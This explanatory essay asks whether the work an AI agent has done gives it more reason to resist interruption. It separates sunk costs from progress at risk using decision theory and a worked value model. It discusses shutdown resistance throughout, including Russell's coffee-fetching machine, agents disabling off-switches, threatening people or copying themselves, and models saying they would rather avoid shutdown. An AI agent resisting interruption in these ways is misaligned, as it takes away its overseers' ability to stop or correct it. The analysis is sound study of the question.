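# Sunk progress and progress at risk: does invested work give an AI agent more reason to avoid interruption?

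## What does it mean to say that more invested work means more resistance?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of text-producing system behind chatbots. Additional software, called a scaffold, gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the results back to it. An agent asked to repair a faulty program will read the code, try a fix, run the tests, read the error message and try something else, possibly for hours, without further instructions.

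An agent pursues an objective if its choices tend towards some outcome. Whether software can really want anything is a hard question, but the arguments about stopping agents mostly don't depend on the answer. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses only the idea of an agent that acts as if it wants something. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which plays chess as if it knew that a rook is worth more than a knight and as if it wanted to win. Saying that an agent wants something, or has reason to do something, can be shorthand for this kind of behaviour. The shorthand fits a chess program better than a language model, whose training and standing instructions shape its behaviour alongside any goal a user types in.

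### The coffee machine

Almost any objective gives an agent a reason to stay switched on. The best-known version of this argument is in *Human Compatible* (2019), where the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a machine whose job is to fetch coffee. If the machine is intelligent enough, it understands that it will fail if someone switches it off before it gets back. It therefore has a reason to stay on and to disable its off-switch, even if nobody has built in a fear of death. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same applies to a machine that is curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi.

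Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the passage and draws attention to the words "more or less". Russell expects this behaviour from machines with "more or less any definite objective", which leaves room for exceptions. Conitzer explores one exception, an agent whose main goal is to get itself shut down and which does useful work only because it can't achieve that.

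It also requires an agent that knows people might stop it and can act to prevent that. Thornley observes that MuZero meets neither condition, so whether it shuts down depends only on what its operators want. A more capable agent could disable its off-switch, make promises or threats, copy itself to another server or block access to its power source. Thornley also points to early signs of the reasoning in language models, some of which wrote, when researchers asked, that they would rather avoid shutdown because it would keep them from achieving their goals. What models write when asked is much weaker evidence than what they do.

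Russell's argument doesn't depend on how much of the work is done. A machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on even before it starts.

### Two readings of one claim

People often add that the more work an agent has put into a task, the more it will resist interruption. On this view, an agent that would comply if stopped after five minutes would argue, or do something worse, if stopped after five hours. This sounds like common sense, probably because people behave that way, but it can mean two different things.

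Suppose you paid sixty pounds for a non-refundable theatre ticket, and on the night you have a heavy cold and would much rather stay in. You go anyway, because you paid for the ticket. If a friend had given it to you, you would have stayed home. The evening would be equally miserable in both cases, so your only reason for going is money you can't get back whether you go or not.

Now suppose you have been typing for three hours without saving, and a colleague reaches to unplug the computer. You grab the colleague's arm. You can't get the three hours back, just as you can't get the sixty pounds back. But the text is still on the screen, and if the computer is unplugged you will have to write it again. You would grab the arm just as quickly if someone else had done the typing and you needed the result.

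On the sunk-cost reading of the claim, an agent resists interruption because of what it has already spent on the task, like the theatre-goer who sets out into the cold. On the progress reading, it resists, like the typist, to protect something its work has created that the interruption would destroy.

An interruption is any outside event that stops an agent's work on a task, temporarily or permanently. Switching the agent off is one example, but a user changing the question halfway through and a server crashing also count. Technical failures are routine. METR, a nonprofit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, starts about a thousand test runs when it evaluates a model, and its staff often have to restart some of them because the computing infrastructure has broken. Agents can also avoid interruptions that are only temporary. Conitzer cites experiments on curiosity-driven learning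 in which game-playing agents avoided dying even when death only returned them to the beginning of the game, because the beginning had become too familiar to be worth seeing again.

Resistance is anything an agent does to make an interruption less likely or less effective. Thornley lists alarming forms, such as making threats and disabling switches. A milder form is telling a user who tries to stop the agent that it is nearly done and would like to finish first, if that reply makes the user less likely to stop it.

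A sunk cost is time, money, computation or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. For language-model agents, the most convenient unit for measuring it is the token, a small chunk of text that models read and write. Usable progress is whatever earlier work has left behind that reduces the time or resources needed to finish, or makes finishing more likely. A half-written program is usable progress, and so is a list of failed repairs, since it saves the agent from trying them again.

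The same hours of work usually produce both a sunk cost and some usable progress, so people easily confuse the two readings. But an agent can have one without the other. One agent might have used a million tokens on an approach that led nowhere and taught it nothing, while another has just started but found a nearly complete program in its folder. The first agent should resist interruption more if sunk costs drive resistance, and the second should resist more if usable progress does.

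### Who holds which view

Both ideas appear in informal writing about AI. In *some potential dangers of rationality training*, a discussion thread on the web forum LessWrong, participants argue over whether the sunk cost fallacy (the habit of continuing because of what one has already spent) might benefit people. One commenter suggests that the human brain has this habit to counteract boredom and keep it from giving up on tasks too early. An AI, in the commenter's view, would instead calculate the expected value of each thing it could be doing, so for it "the sunk cost fallacy would be unnecessary".

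Another comment in the thread gives the example of an agent that takes on Task A, which needs five hours and pays $200. Two hours in, it discovers Task B, which also needs five hours and pays $300. Finishing A now pays $200 for three more hours, or about $67 an hour, while B pays $60 an hour. So the agent should finish A, and it can reach that conclusion without any sunk-cost effect.

At the outset, Task A paid $40 an hour and B was clearly the better job. After two hours of work, A was better because fewer hours remained. The agent gave no weight to the hours it had already worked. An outside observer would see it refuse a switch it would have accepted at the start, and might well call it stubborn.

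Another commenter in the thread objects that the phrase "simply maximize expected utility" hides a great deal of complexity, and that the calculation leaves out what an agent may learn from the task. The same discussion mentions an imaginary AI that escapes the fallacy by constantly switching tasks, so escaping it does not guarantee good decisions. Whether a habit of persistence can be useful is a question for decision theory. The objection does not refute the first commenter's calculation, but it suggests that "an AI would just calculate" describes an ideal agent, which actual agents may fall short of.

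*Agent Sunk Costs* (2026), a note of a few lines with a diagram, presents both readings. In the diagram, a person asks an agent a question and adds "or is that too complicated?", either before sending the question or after the agent has started work. By the traditional standard of coherence, the agent should reach the same assessment in both cases, and if it persists to justify the tokens it has used, it commits a version of the sunk cost fallacy. The note then adds a qualification: "Spent tokens are gone; partial work exists." Carrying on is rational if changing course would destroy the partial work.

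The qualification damages the diagram more than it may seem to, because the agent may already have half an answer when the late remark arrives. The two branches are then different situations, and an agent that assesses them differently isn't necessarily making a mistake. We would expect greater reluctance to change course late in a task under either reading, so observing it can't by itself show which is right.

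A forum argument and a short note are limited evidence, and neither contains an experiment. They also concern changes of task or direction, and it takes further argument to connect turning down a better-paid job with disabling an off-switch.

### Longer tasks

The question mattered little in practice when agents could manage only a few minutes' worth of work, because an agent lost almost nothing by starting again. The amount of work agents can manage has since grown quickly.

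METR tracks the change with a measure it calls the time horizon. It measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a given agent would succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports a time horizon of around 110 minutes for then-leading models such as OpenAI's o3. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were testing public models on a new set of tasks, some far longer than any in the old set (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish jobs that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

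These hours are how long the tasks would take a person. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and an agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. A job that would take a person a working week might take an agent a day or less. The time horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent has put into a task by the time someone stops it.

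It is a better guide to what the agent may have built up. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each do one. Its model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems "that only make sense if you know what you already tried". Partway through a job like that, an agent knows things that a fresh copy starting from the original instructions wouldn't.

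Agents perform much less impressively on everyday work than the headline figure suggests. Faisal also reports calculations by the author Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by two of the companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, Naam put the time horizon on real-world tasks at about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. He used a stricter standard than METR's 50 per cent, and the work was messier, so we should expect some gap. But the question of interruption also comes up when an agent is heading for failure, because it still accumulates files and notes and uses tokens, and its user may have more reason to stop it.

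People now give AI agents tasks long enough to be worth interrupting. Does the work an agent has already done give it more reason to avoid interruption? If so, is the reason the effort it has already put in or the progress it could lose?

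## Why should a forward-looking agent ignore what it has spent, and when should it not?

Economics textbooks teach that decision-makers should ignore sunk costs. Suppose an agent has already spent S on a task. It can spend a further C₁ to finish and gain a benefit B₁, or spend C₂ on another task and gain B₂. Counting from the beginning, finishing yields B₁ − C₁ − S and switching yields B₂ − C₂ − S. The difference is (B₁ − C₁) − (B₂ − C₂), which doesn't include S, so the better choice is the same whether the agent has spent ten tokens or ten million.

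Stopping altogether has a value of −S, so S drops out of that comparison too. The agent should carry on whenever the remaining benefit exceeds the remaining cost, even if it should never have started. Suppose it has spent $80 and needs to spend another $30 to finish a job that pays $50. It should finish, because it would then lose $60 in total instead of $80. Ignoring sunk costs here is a reason to continue, although people often hear it as advice to give up sooner, and it would be a mistake to stop because the total bill is more than the job pays.

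The philosophy paper *Moral Sunk Costs* describes a more troubling version. You start out believing that a goal justifies up to a certain amount of harm. You then cause harm without making any progress, but you could still reach the goal by causing further harm that is, on its own, within your original limit. If you weigh only the further harm against the goal, you should go ahead, although the total harm will exceed what you thought the goal justified. If the next attempt fails too, you can reason the same way again. You would stop only if you lowered your estimate of your chances or capped the total harm.

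The subtraction removes S, but S may have bought something that changes B₁ or C₁. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer (1985) discuss a nuclear-industry executive's plan to start building power plants before protesters notice. The executive expects that nobody in their right mind will stop the industry once there are "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, and it is if the thought is that so much money mustn't go to waste. But a half-built plant usually costs less to finish than an unbuilt one, and that can be a good reason to finish it.

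The subtraction also works only if S is a separate term in every total. It isn't separate when the agent is short of money, because losing another $30 matters more when you have $40 left than when you have $4,000. Past spending then affects the choice, but only through the remaining balance, so an agent that began with $40 and had spent nothing would choose the same way.

### Cutting the tree

Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, defines honouring sunk costs as choosing one option over another when, with all else held fixed, you would have chosen the other had you not sunk the costs.

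In Doody's main example, you bought a $100 ticket to *La Traviata* two weeks ago, but tonight you would rather stay in. Suppose an evening at the opera is worth $40 to you and one at home is worth $60.

```
Two weeks ago
 |-- don't buy --> evening at home               60
 |-- buy ($100)
      |
      Tonight
       |-- go ----> evening at the opera   40 - 100 = -60
       |-- stay --> evening at home        60 - 100 = -40
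```

You can no longer reach the best outcome, which is at the top of the tree. Of the two that remain, staying in is better by $20. If we cut the tree at "Tonight" and discard everything above it, you have a ticket, a free evening and no history. Going is worth $40 and staying in is worth $60, so staying in is still better by $20. If you would stay in after the cut but go to the opera in the full tree, you are honouring sunk costs.

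This is a test of rationality only if we assume what decision theorists call separability, which means that the choice at any point in a decision tree should match the choice in a shorter tree that begins at that point. Gwern's *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a blog commenter who similarly advises pretending, every so often, that you were "magically teleported into your current situation" and asking what you would do next.

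To apply the test, you have to decide what to hold fixed, which isn't always obvious. Suppose you still want to go, but a ticket at the door would cost $1,000. You would have stayed home if you hadn't already bought one, but you aren't honouring sunk costs by going. As Doody points out, the cut tree has to keep the ticket because it is part of your present situation. It's less clear whether the tree should also keep your guilt. If wasting tickets reliably makes you miserable, that misery lies in the future, but it comes from the purchase that the cut removes.

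For an AI agent, the cut tree must keep everything that earlier work left behind, including the files, the context, the remaining budget and any position in the outside world. Two copies of an agent could match on all of these and differ only in that one did the work and the other inherited it. If the one that did the work would go further to avoid an interruption, it is honouring sunk costs. If both would go equally far, and further than a copy with an empty folder, they are protecting usable progress.

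Not everyone accepts separability. Some philosophers think a rational agent may choose a plan and stick to it even when it would choose differently if starting afresh. Brian Weatherson's blog post *Sunk Costs* (2004) distinguishes this from sunk-cost reasoning and observes that many opponents of purely consequence-based decision theory recommend sticking to plans, while few recommend honouring sunk costs. An agent that sticks to plans as such should be as firm after ten tokens as after ten million, whereas one that honours sunk costs should become firmer as it spends more. Doody notes that you might buy the opera ticket purely to have the option, with no plan to go unless you feel like it, and still feel some pressure to go.

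### An agent that pays to quit

*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) describes mathematically how an agent that honours sunk costs behaves. The agent moves through a network of steps towards a reward. Each step has a cost, and chance determines where it leads. The agent can quit at any time, and an unbiased agent quits when the expected payoff from continuing falls below zero. A biased agent acts as if quitting carried a penalty of λ times everything it has spent so far, where λ = 0 means no bias. It therefore continues as long as the expected payoff is at least −λ × (past cost).

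In the paper's example, a slot machine pays $10 with a probability of one in three, so the average payout is $3.33. A round normally costs $4, but the casino offers the first for $3. The player therefore gains 33 cents on average in the first round and loses 67 cents on average in the next. An unbiased player plays once and leaves. For a player with λ = 1/3 who has just lost the first round, leaving feels like losing a third of the $3 spent, or $1. That is worse than the expected loss of 67 cents from playing again, so the player stays.

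Unlike the unbiased player, the biased player responds to the size of the past cost. If the casino had sold the first round for $1, leaving would have felt like losing only 33 cents, and the biased player would have quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this player naive because it doesn't foresee its own bias and so expects to play only once. In a task they construct to show the danger, a naive agent's loss grows exponentially with the number of steps. The agent always plans to take one more step and then give up. But each step after the first costs the most the agent will pay to avoid quitting, so each payment multiplies its past costs by 1 + λ and makes it willing to pay more for the next. With λ = 1/3, ten such steps multiply the past costs almost eighteenfold.

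A sophisticated agent knows about its bias but can't switch it off. At the slot machine, it works out that losing the first round will lead it to play the second, which lowers the value of starting to −11 cents, so it never plays and misses a good first bet. Planning is also much harder for it. An unbiased agent can work backwards from the goal because its best choice at each step doesn't depend on how it got there. The sophisticated agent also has to account for its route, since different routes to the same step may have required different investments. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that finding its best policy is at least as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, a problem with no known efficient solution.

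The model doesn't include interruptions, so its implications for resistance depend on how we extend it. If the penalty applies however the task ends, the agent will spend up to λ times its past costs, plus the value of anything else it stands to lose, to keep others from stopping it. This is a pure sunk-cost effect, because the agent's reluctance to stop grows with its past costs even if the work has achieved nothing. If the penalty applies only when the agent itself decides to give up, an interruption lets it stop without the penalty, so an agent trapped in a losing task would have reason to welcome one.

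### When past spending is evidence

Kleinberg and colleagues add in a footnote that it can be rational to consider past costs, citing *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010). McAfee and colleagues argue that past spending can carry information, affect reputation and use up limited money or time, and that much of what looks like the sunk cost fallacy is a sensible response to one of these effects.

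Information matters because an agent often doesn't know at the start how much work a task will need, and each failed attempt is evidence about how much remains. What this evidence implies depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the next unit of effort finishes the job given that the earlier ones didn't. Suppose an agent is looking for a bug. In one case, the bug is equally likely to be in any of ten files, and the agent checks them one by one. In another, each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. In a third, there's an even chance that no fix exists, and if one does exist, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The table gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

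| Failed attempts so far | One of ten files | Independent attempts | Possibly no fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 11% | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 6% |

Every failure is a reason to keep going in the search through ten files, but a reason to stop when there may be no fix. McAfee and colleagues, in a passage Gwern quotes, point out that past investment is irrelevant to the decision only in the special case where the hazard is exactly constant.

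A large loss may show that a project's returns vary more than expected. The option to continue is often worth more when returns vary more, because the agent can keep going if the results are good and quit if they are bad. So a loss can be a reason to continue even though it suggests a lower average return.

None of this violates separability, because the agent's beliefs are part of its present situation and still count when its past is ignored. A newcomer given the list of failed attempts would draw the same conclusions without having made any of those attempts. An agent with no preferences about its past could therefore become more willing to continue, or more willing to stop, as it spends more.

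Budgets and deadlines work in a similar way. Suppose a user has capped an agent at a million tokens, and it has used 900,000. It can finish the job if that takes 50,000 more, but it can't start over if that would take 300,000. The 900,000 tokens matter because they leave only 100,000, and an agent that started with 100,000 and the same half-finished work would be in the same position. McAfee and colleagues argue that it makes sense to abandon current projects less readily as the time left for projects shrinks, because less time remains to recover the investment in a new one.

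A forward-looking agent can also consider its reputation, because the effects on it lie in the future. If people think less of someone who changes course, that person has a reason not to, which they can weigh against other reasons. This applies to an AI agent only if its objective depends on how others treat it later, for example whether a customer hires it again. An agent that cares only about its current task has no reason to protect its reputation beyond that task.

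### When the reasons are gone and the bill remains

Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, consider a forgetful investor with a two-stage project. In the first stage, the investor learns what the project will be worth, X, and what it costs to start, c₁. In the second, the investor learns what it costs to finish, c₂. An investor who remembers X should finish whenever c₂ is less than X, regardless of c₁.

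Now suppose that by the second stage the investor has forgotten X but still knows the starting cost, c₁. A high c₁ suggests that X looked good at the time, because a sensible investor wouldn't pay a lot to start a project that looked mediocre.

Suppose X is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the investor expects finishing to cost 20 on average. In a simple version of the model, the investor assumes at the start that it will complete every project it begins, so it begins only if X is at least c₁ + 20. With a starting cost of 10, it accepts projects worth 30 or more, which are worth 65 on average. With a starting cost of 50, it accepts only projects worth 70 or more, and the average rises to 85. Once it has forgotten X, the investor should therefore pay up to 65 to finish the first kind of project and up to 85 to finish the second. To an onlooker, this willingness to pay more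 after spending more would look like the sunk cost fallacy.

Economists call this pattern the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding after they knew it would lose money. Baliga and Ely show that the opposite, which they call the pro-rata effect, can happen if projects that are expensive to start also tend to be expensive later. A high c₁ is then bad news about X, and the forgetful investor may become more inclined to quit.

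They tested the idea in an experiment. Participants learned a project's profit and starting cost, and later learned the cost of finishing, which was unrelated to the starting cost. When participants could see all the information at the second stage, they were more likely to quit after a high starting cost, as though adding it to the cost of finishing. When they had to remember the profit, the bias reversed, and they were roughly 20 to 30 per cent more likely to finish if the starting cost had been high.

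The reversal fits the theory, but the result with full information doesn't, because the starting cost should have had no effect there. Baliga and Ely suggest that people may carry over a habit from ordinary life, where a high early cost is often followed by more costs. That's plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

The model also covers an organisation whose managers change. A new executive who inherits a project can see what it has cost but not why it was approved. A language-model agent can be in a similar position. Because its context is limited, the scaffold may cut or summarise older material during a long task. The agent might then find a log of six hours' work on one approach, but not the reasoning behind it. It can treat those six hours as a sign that the approach once looked promising without committing a fallacy.

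How strongly the hours spent on an approach suggest that it is worthwhile depends on how they came to be spent. In Baliga and Ely's model, the investor knows the starting cost before deciding to pay it, so the cost is evidence of what the investor thought the project was worth. An agent often doesn't know how long an approach will take. Six hours that it deliberately set aside are good evidence that the approach looked worthwhile, but six hours that accumulated through unexpected errors may be evidence of the opposite. The agent may also never have judged whether the task was worth doing, because a user assigned it. If that user interrupts, they probably know the task's value better than the agent could infer it from the hours spent. An agent that records why it chose an approach and what it expected to gain has much less need to make such inferences.

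### Caring about the past itself

Some philosophers think the past can matter for reasons beyond the information it gives us and what it leaves behind. Callahan (2013), in *One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs*, quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson on a couple who have devoted their lives to a restaurant as an alternative to mass-produced commercialism. Anderson observes that, on the economists' view, they should weigh the restaurant's future exactly as another couple would who shared their values but had just inherited it. But if the devoted couple sold, their life stories would become those of successful sell-outs, and Anderson thinks that matters. A reader replies that this is a forward-looking reason.

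The disagreement is about whether the past and future can be valued separately. If the value of a whole course of events is g(past) + v(future), the past adds the same amount to every option and drops out of the comparison, as in the cancellation argument. But someone might also value how the past and future fit together. This adds a term r(past, future), which can differ between finishing and stopping.

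Kauppinen points out in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* that standard decision theory can't rule out such a term, because it requires preferences to be coherent but is neutral about their content. Someone can consistently prefer a worse concert and a used ticket to a better concert and a wasted one. To call that person irrational, we need a view about which preferences are reasonable. Bass argues in *Sunk Costs* that this is harder than it looks, because if honouring sunk costs is always irrational, then so are other common practices that nobody objects to, and there is no satisfactory way to separate the two.

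### Nozick's pill

In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991), the philosopher Robert Nozick defends honouring sunk costs. He imagines someone who thinks it would be good to attend many concerts this year but knows that, when each evening comes, staying at home will seem more attractive. A small reward close at hand can seem better than a larger, later one, even to a person who prefers the larger one both beforehand and afterwards. So this person buys tickets early, although they will still be on sale at the door, because someone who doesn't want to waste a ticket is more likely to go.

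In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, the concert-goer is using a positive λ. If staying home beats going by $20 on the night, a λ of 0.25 on a $100 ticket adds a $25 penalty for staying home, which is enough to outweigh the $20. Nozick suggests that we might be wise to refuse a pill that would permanently stop us honouring sunk costs, because we would lose a way of using one irrational tendency to check another.

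David Steele criticised the argument in *Ethics* in 1996. As Doody explains, his main objection was that Nozick gives a reason to be the kind of person who honours sunk costs, not a reason to go to the opera tonight. The difference is clear if we change when the pill is offered. Two weeks ahead, the concert-goer should refuse it. On the night itself, when staying home looks better, the same person would have good reason to take it. The benefit comes from having the disposition, and it is an ordinary future benefit.

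Nozick anticipates the objection that an otherwise perfectly rational person would have no use for such a tool. He answers that it might still be useful in dealing with other people. If they know you will stick to a project even when a threat makes that costly, they have less reason to threaten you. The Prindle Institute for Ethics (2022) gives a friendlier example, in which you convince a doubtful friend that you'll come to a concert by showing them your ticket. This works because the friend knows that you honour sunk costs. Weatherson is less impressed by this kind of argument. He compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. This can work, but it is a terrible strategy if circumstances change.

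Nozick's defence could apply to an AI agent only in two situations. In the first, the agent's preferences reverse as small rewards come near, so it needs protection from its own later choices. An agent that ranks outcomes the same way throughout does not have this problem. In the second, the agent deals with others who know about its disposition and adjust to it. If people know that an agent becomes immovable once it has started, they might be less likely to try to stop it late, but they might equally be more likely to stop it early or use a different agent.

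### Redeeming earlier efforts

Thomas Kelly's defence does depend on how past and future actions are related. In *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004), his central idea is that present actions can redeem past ones. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?*, Kelly describes people who laboured for a valuable project and can no longer complete it. If you can finish it, you can determine whether their efforts were in vain. You can't give them their years back, but it seems reasonable to care whether those years led to anything.

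Kauppinen defends a related view with an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. In 1618 nobody could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, however much they knew about that year's events, because later events made them the beginning of that war. Later events can change the significance of earlier ones without causing anything in the past.

Kauppinen concludes that an investment is sunk only if nothing you do now or later can make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. The price of a concert ticket is sunk, but a lawyer's years of struggle with addiction may not be, if the lawyer can give them value by working with young people who have the same problem. In Kauppinen's example, the lawyer would be just as happy and do just as much good in another job, and could take a pill to forget the struggle, so expected regret doesn't explain the lawyer's reason to work with young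 people.

This looks like an exception. Removing the sacrifices from the decision tree may change the choice, yet the person who cares about them is making no obvious mistake. But the exception is narrow, because redemption requires some prospect of success and so gives no reason to invest more in a hopeless project. Weatherson also wants a fuller account of which past actions are worth redeeming. His example is the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary.

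An AI agent would have this reason only if its objective included keeping earlier work from being wasted, apart from the value of the finished result. A user could create such an objective by telling an agent to make sure that the team's work doesn't go to waste. But the work isn't wasted if the agent hands over its files and another agent completes the project, so this objective gives the agent a much weaker reason to object to being replaced than to the project being cancelled.

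### A flattering story

Doody starts from a puzzle about when people feel pressure to act on sunk costs. If you rent an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and it doesn't rain, you feel no urge to wear it anyway. You also wouldn't feel much pressure to see *La Traviata* if a clerk had mistakenly given you a $100 ticket instead of a banknote when you asked for change. Yet the money is just as lost in these cases as when you buy the ticket on purpose.

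Doody's explanation uses the idea of diachronic misfortune, which you suffer when your decisions lead to an outcome you consider worse than another you could have reached by deciding differently. Buying the ticket and staying at home is a clear case, since you could have stayed at home and kept the $100. Going to the opera hides the misfortune, because nobody can see that you would rather be on the sofa, whereas wearing a raincoat in the sunshine doesn't hide one. On Doody's account, people feel pressure to honour sunk costs when doing so lets them tell a plausible story that nothing went wrong. Social creatures have reason to want such a story, because others prefer partners who are predictable and successful. Doody thinks we have come to want it for its own sake, much as we enjoy sweet things even when they contain no sugar.

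Doody considers the objection that acting for the sake of a flattering story isn't really honouring sunk costs. If unused opera tickets exploded, going to the opera would be sensible, but only because of the explosion. Doody replies that the payment is much more closely linked to the reason for going in the case of the flattering story, since having paid for the ticket is what makes staying at home a misfortune. People who define honouring sunk costs as acting on the bare fact of having paid can still call it irrational, but Doody doubts that anyone ever does it.

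That defends the opera-goer better than it defends honouring sunk costs in general. Doody accepts that someone who mainly wants to make as much money as possible would be irrational to honour them, and the same goes for an agent that cares only about completing its task. Honouring them could be rational for the agent only if it also wanted to look as if it had made no mistakes, whether or not anyone was watching. Training that rewards an agent for seeming successful might produce something close to this, but an agent that simply wanted the reward would be pursuing a future benefit like any other.

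Even an agent with that concern might not mind an interruption much. Doody notes that a severe enough blizzard removes the pressure to go to the opera, because no one would believe that you preferred going out in it to never having bought the ticket. When a user openly stops an agent, everyone can see why the task is unfinished, so they have little reason to blame the agent's judgement. They may still blame it to some extent, since Doody also cites evidence that people judge decisions by their results even when they know exactly how someone made them.

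## What does an interruption cost, and does the cost grow as work proceeds?

An interruption costs an agent the difference between what it could have achieved without the interruption and what it can still achieve after it. If s is the agent's present state and s′ is the state in which the interruption would leave it, then:

loss from interruption = V(s) − V(s′)

V, the continuation value, is the benefits the agent expects from a state onward, minus the remaining costs, if it acts as well as it can. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, call nearly the same quantity a value function.

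A state includes everything that affects what the agent can do next, but not the resources the agent used to get there. Past resource use therefore appears in neither term of the formula.

A simple example makes it possible to put numbers on this. An agent takes on a job that needs ten hours of useful work. Each hour of work costs 4, made up of 3 for computing and 1 for the delay, because the client is waiting. The client pays 100 when the job is finished and nothing before. The agent's objective is the payment minus the costs, whoever does the work. After w useful hours, 10 − w hours remain, so:

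V = 100 − 4 × (10 − w) = 60 + 4w

The job is worth 60 at the start, 80 at the halfway point and 96 after nine hours. An hour that produces no progress and teaches the agent nothing does not count towards w, so it does not change V.

### Kinds of interruption

*Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) sorts the ways of recovering from a computer failure into three classes. Under "resume", the job continues from where it stopped. Under "replace", the system drops the job and takes a different but similar one. Under "restart", the same job starts again from the beginning. A restart happens when an error during a file transfer makes the computer discard the part it has already received. It also happens when a call to a helpline is cut off and the caller has to queue again and explain everything to someone new.

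Saving work during a task allows a compromise between resuming where it stopped and restarting from the beginning. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (Sodre, 2018) describes a task divided by checkpoints that returns to the last checkpoint it passed after a failure.

In all these schemes, the same machine continues the work. The user of an AI agent can also hand the job to another worker or end it permanently. Suppose the user does either in the running example after nine useful hours, when V is 96.

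| Interruption at hour 9 | What is left to do | V(s′) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour pause | Wait an hour at a cost of 1, then work the last hour | 95 | 1 |
| Handover | Brief the new worker at a cost of 3, then work the last hour | 93 | 3 |
| Return to a checkpoint at hour 8 | Work the last two hours | 92 | 4 |
| Restart | Work all ten hours | 60 | 36 |
| Replacement by a similar job | Work ten hours on the new job | 60 | 36 |
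| Termination | Nothing | 0 | 96 |

The agent has spent 36 in every row, yet the loss ranges from 1 to 96. How long an agent has worked is a poor guide to what it has to lose unless we also know what kind of interruption it faces.

The figure for the pause assumes that the agent resumes the work afterwards, which real agents don't always do. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests voice agents that can listen while they speak. A simulated user interrupts an agent while it is reporting its results, and the agent's instructions explicitly require it to resume. On average, the five agents resumed 74 per cent of the time after a pause but only 49 per cent after a question from the user. Realtime 2 resumed after 5 per cent of pauses. Failing to finish a spoken report is less serious than abandoning nine hours of work, but the formula can easily include the same kind of risk. If a pause at hour 9 carried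 a 26 per cent chance that nobody would ever finish the job, the expected loss would be about 26 instead of 1.

A checkpoint has to cover more for a language-model agent than for a file transfer. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier state, so that what the agent remembers matches what it finds. The agent itself decides to go back when it judges that it is unlikely to get any further along its current path. Going back can therefore be a gain. Suppose the agent in the example spent its ninth hour breaking something that will take two hours to repair. It now has four hours of work ahead, and V is 84. A crash that returned it to the checkpoint at hour 8 would raise V to 92, so the loss from this interruption is −8. An agent that wanted only to finish the job with the least further work would welcome the crash, even though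 it would erase an hour of work already done.

Replacement can also be a gain. The table assumes that the new job is identical to the old one and that the agent's objective covers both. If the new job paid 150 for the same ten hours, it would be worth 110 at the start, and the agent would gain 14 by switching. An agent that cared only about the first job would lose 96 from either switch, because for that agent replacement is the same as termination.

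The loss from a handover depends just as much on the agent's objective. In the example, the loss is only 3 because the agent counts the payment and the costs regardless of who does the work. If it counted only jobs it had finished itself, the loss would be 96.

The briefing cost of 3 is an assumption, but in *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work a takeover involves in practice. They interrupted a coding agent at fixed points in 75 software-repair tasks, froze the files and gave them to a second agent. When both agents ran on Qwen, the second agent took a median of 99 steps (model actions plus tool responses) if it received only the files and the original instructions, and 41 if it also received a full log of the first agent's work. Both figures include the work of finishing the task, so neither is a loss in the formula's sense. But the files were identical in the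 two conditions, so the second agent could have avoided the extra steps with a better briefing.

KC and Budathoki's results also suggest that successors need more steps when the handover comes later in the work. Successors with only the files took a median of 122 steps when the first agent had already failed a test and begun to respond to the failure, compared with 99 across all interruption points. The files don't show which tests the first agent ran or why it made its changes. However, only 31 of the 75 tasks produced an interruption point of this kind, and those tasks may have been harder to begin with.

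### What was there before the work began

The loss from termination is 96 at hour 9, but it would have been 60 before the agent had done anything. That 60 is the baseline stake, which was there from the beginning because the job was worth doing. The remaining 36 is progress at risk, which exists only because of the nine hours of work.

When the client pays on completion, the progress at risk from an interruption is the loss it causes minus the loss it would have caused at hour 0. A one-hour pause causes a loss of 1 at both hour 0 and hour 9, so it puts no progress at risk. A restart causes no loss at hour 0, when there is nothing to redo, so its entire loss at hour 9 is progress at risk.

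Russell's argument about the coffee machine concerns the baseline stake, since it applies before the machine has done any work. That stake doesn't grow as work proceeds, so the claim that agents resist interruption more as they invest more has to be about the progress at risk.

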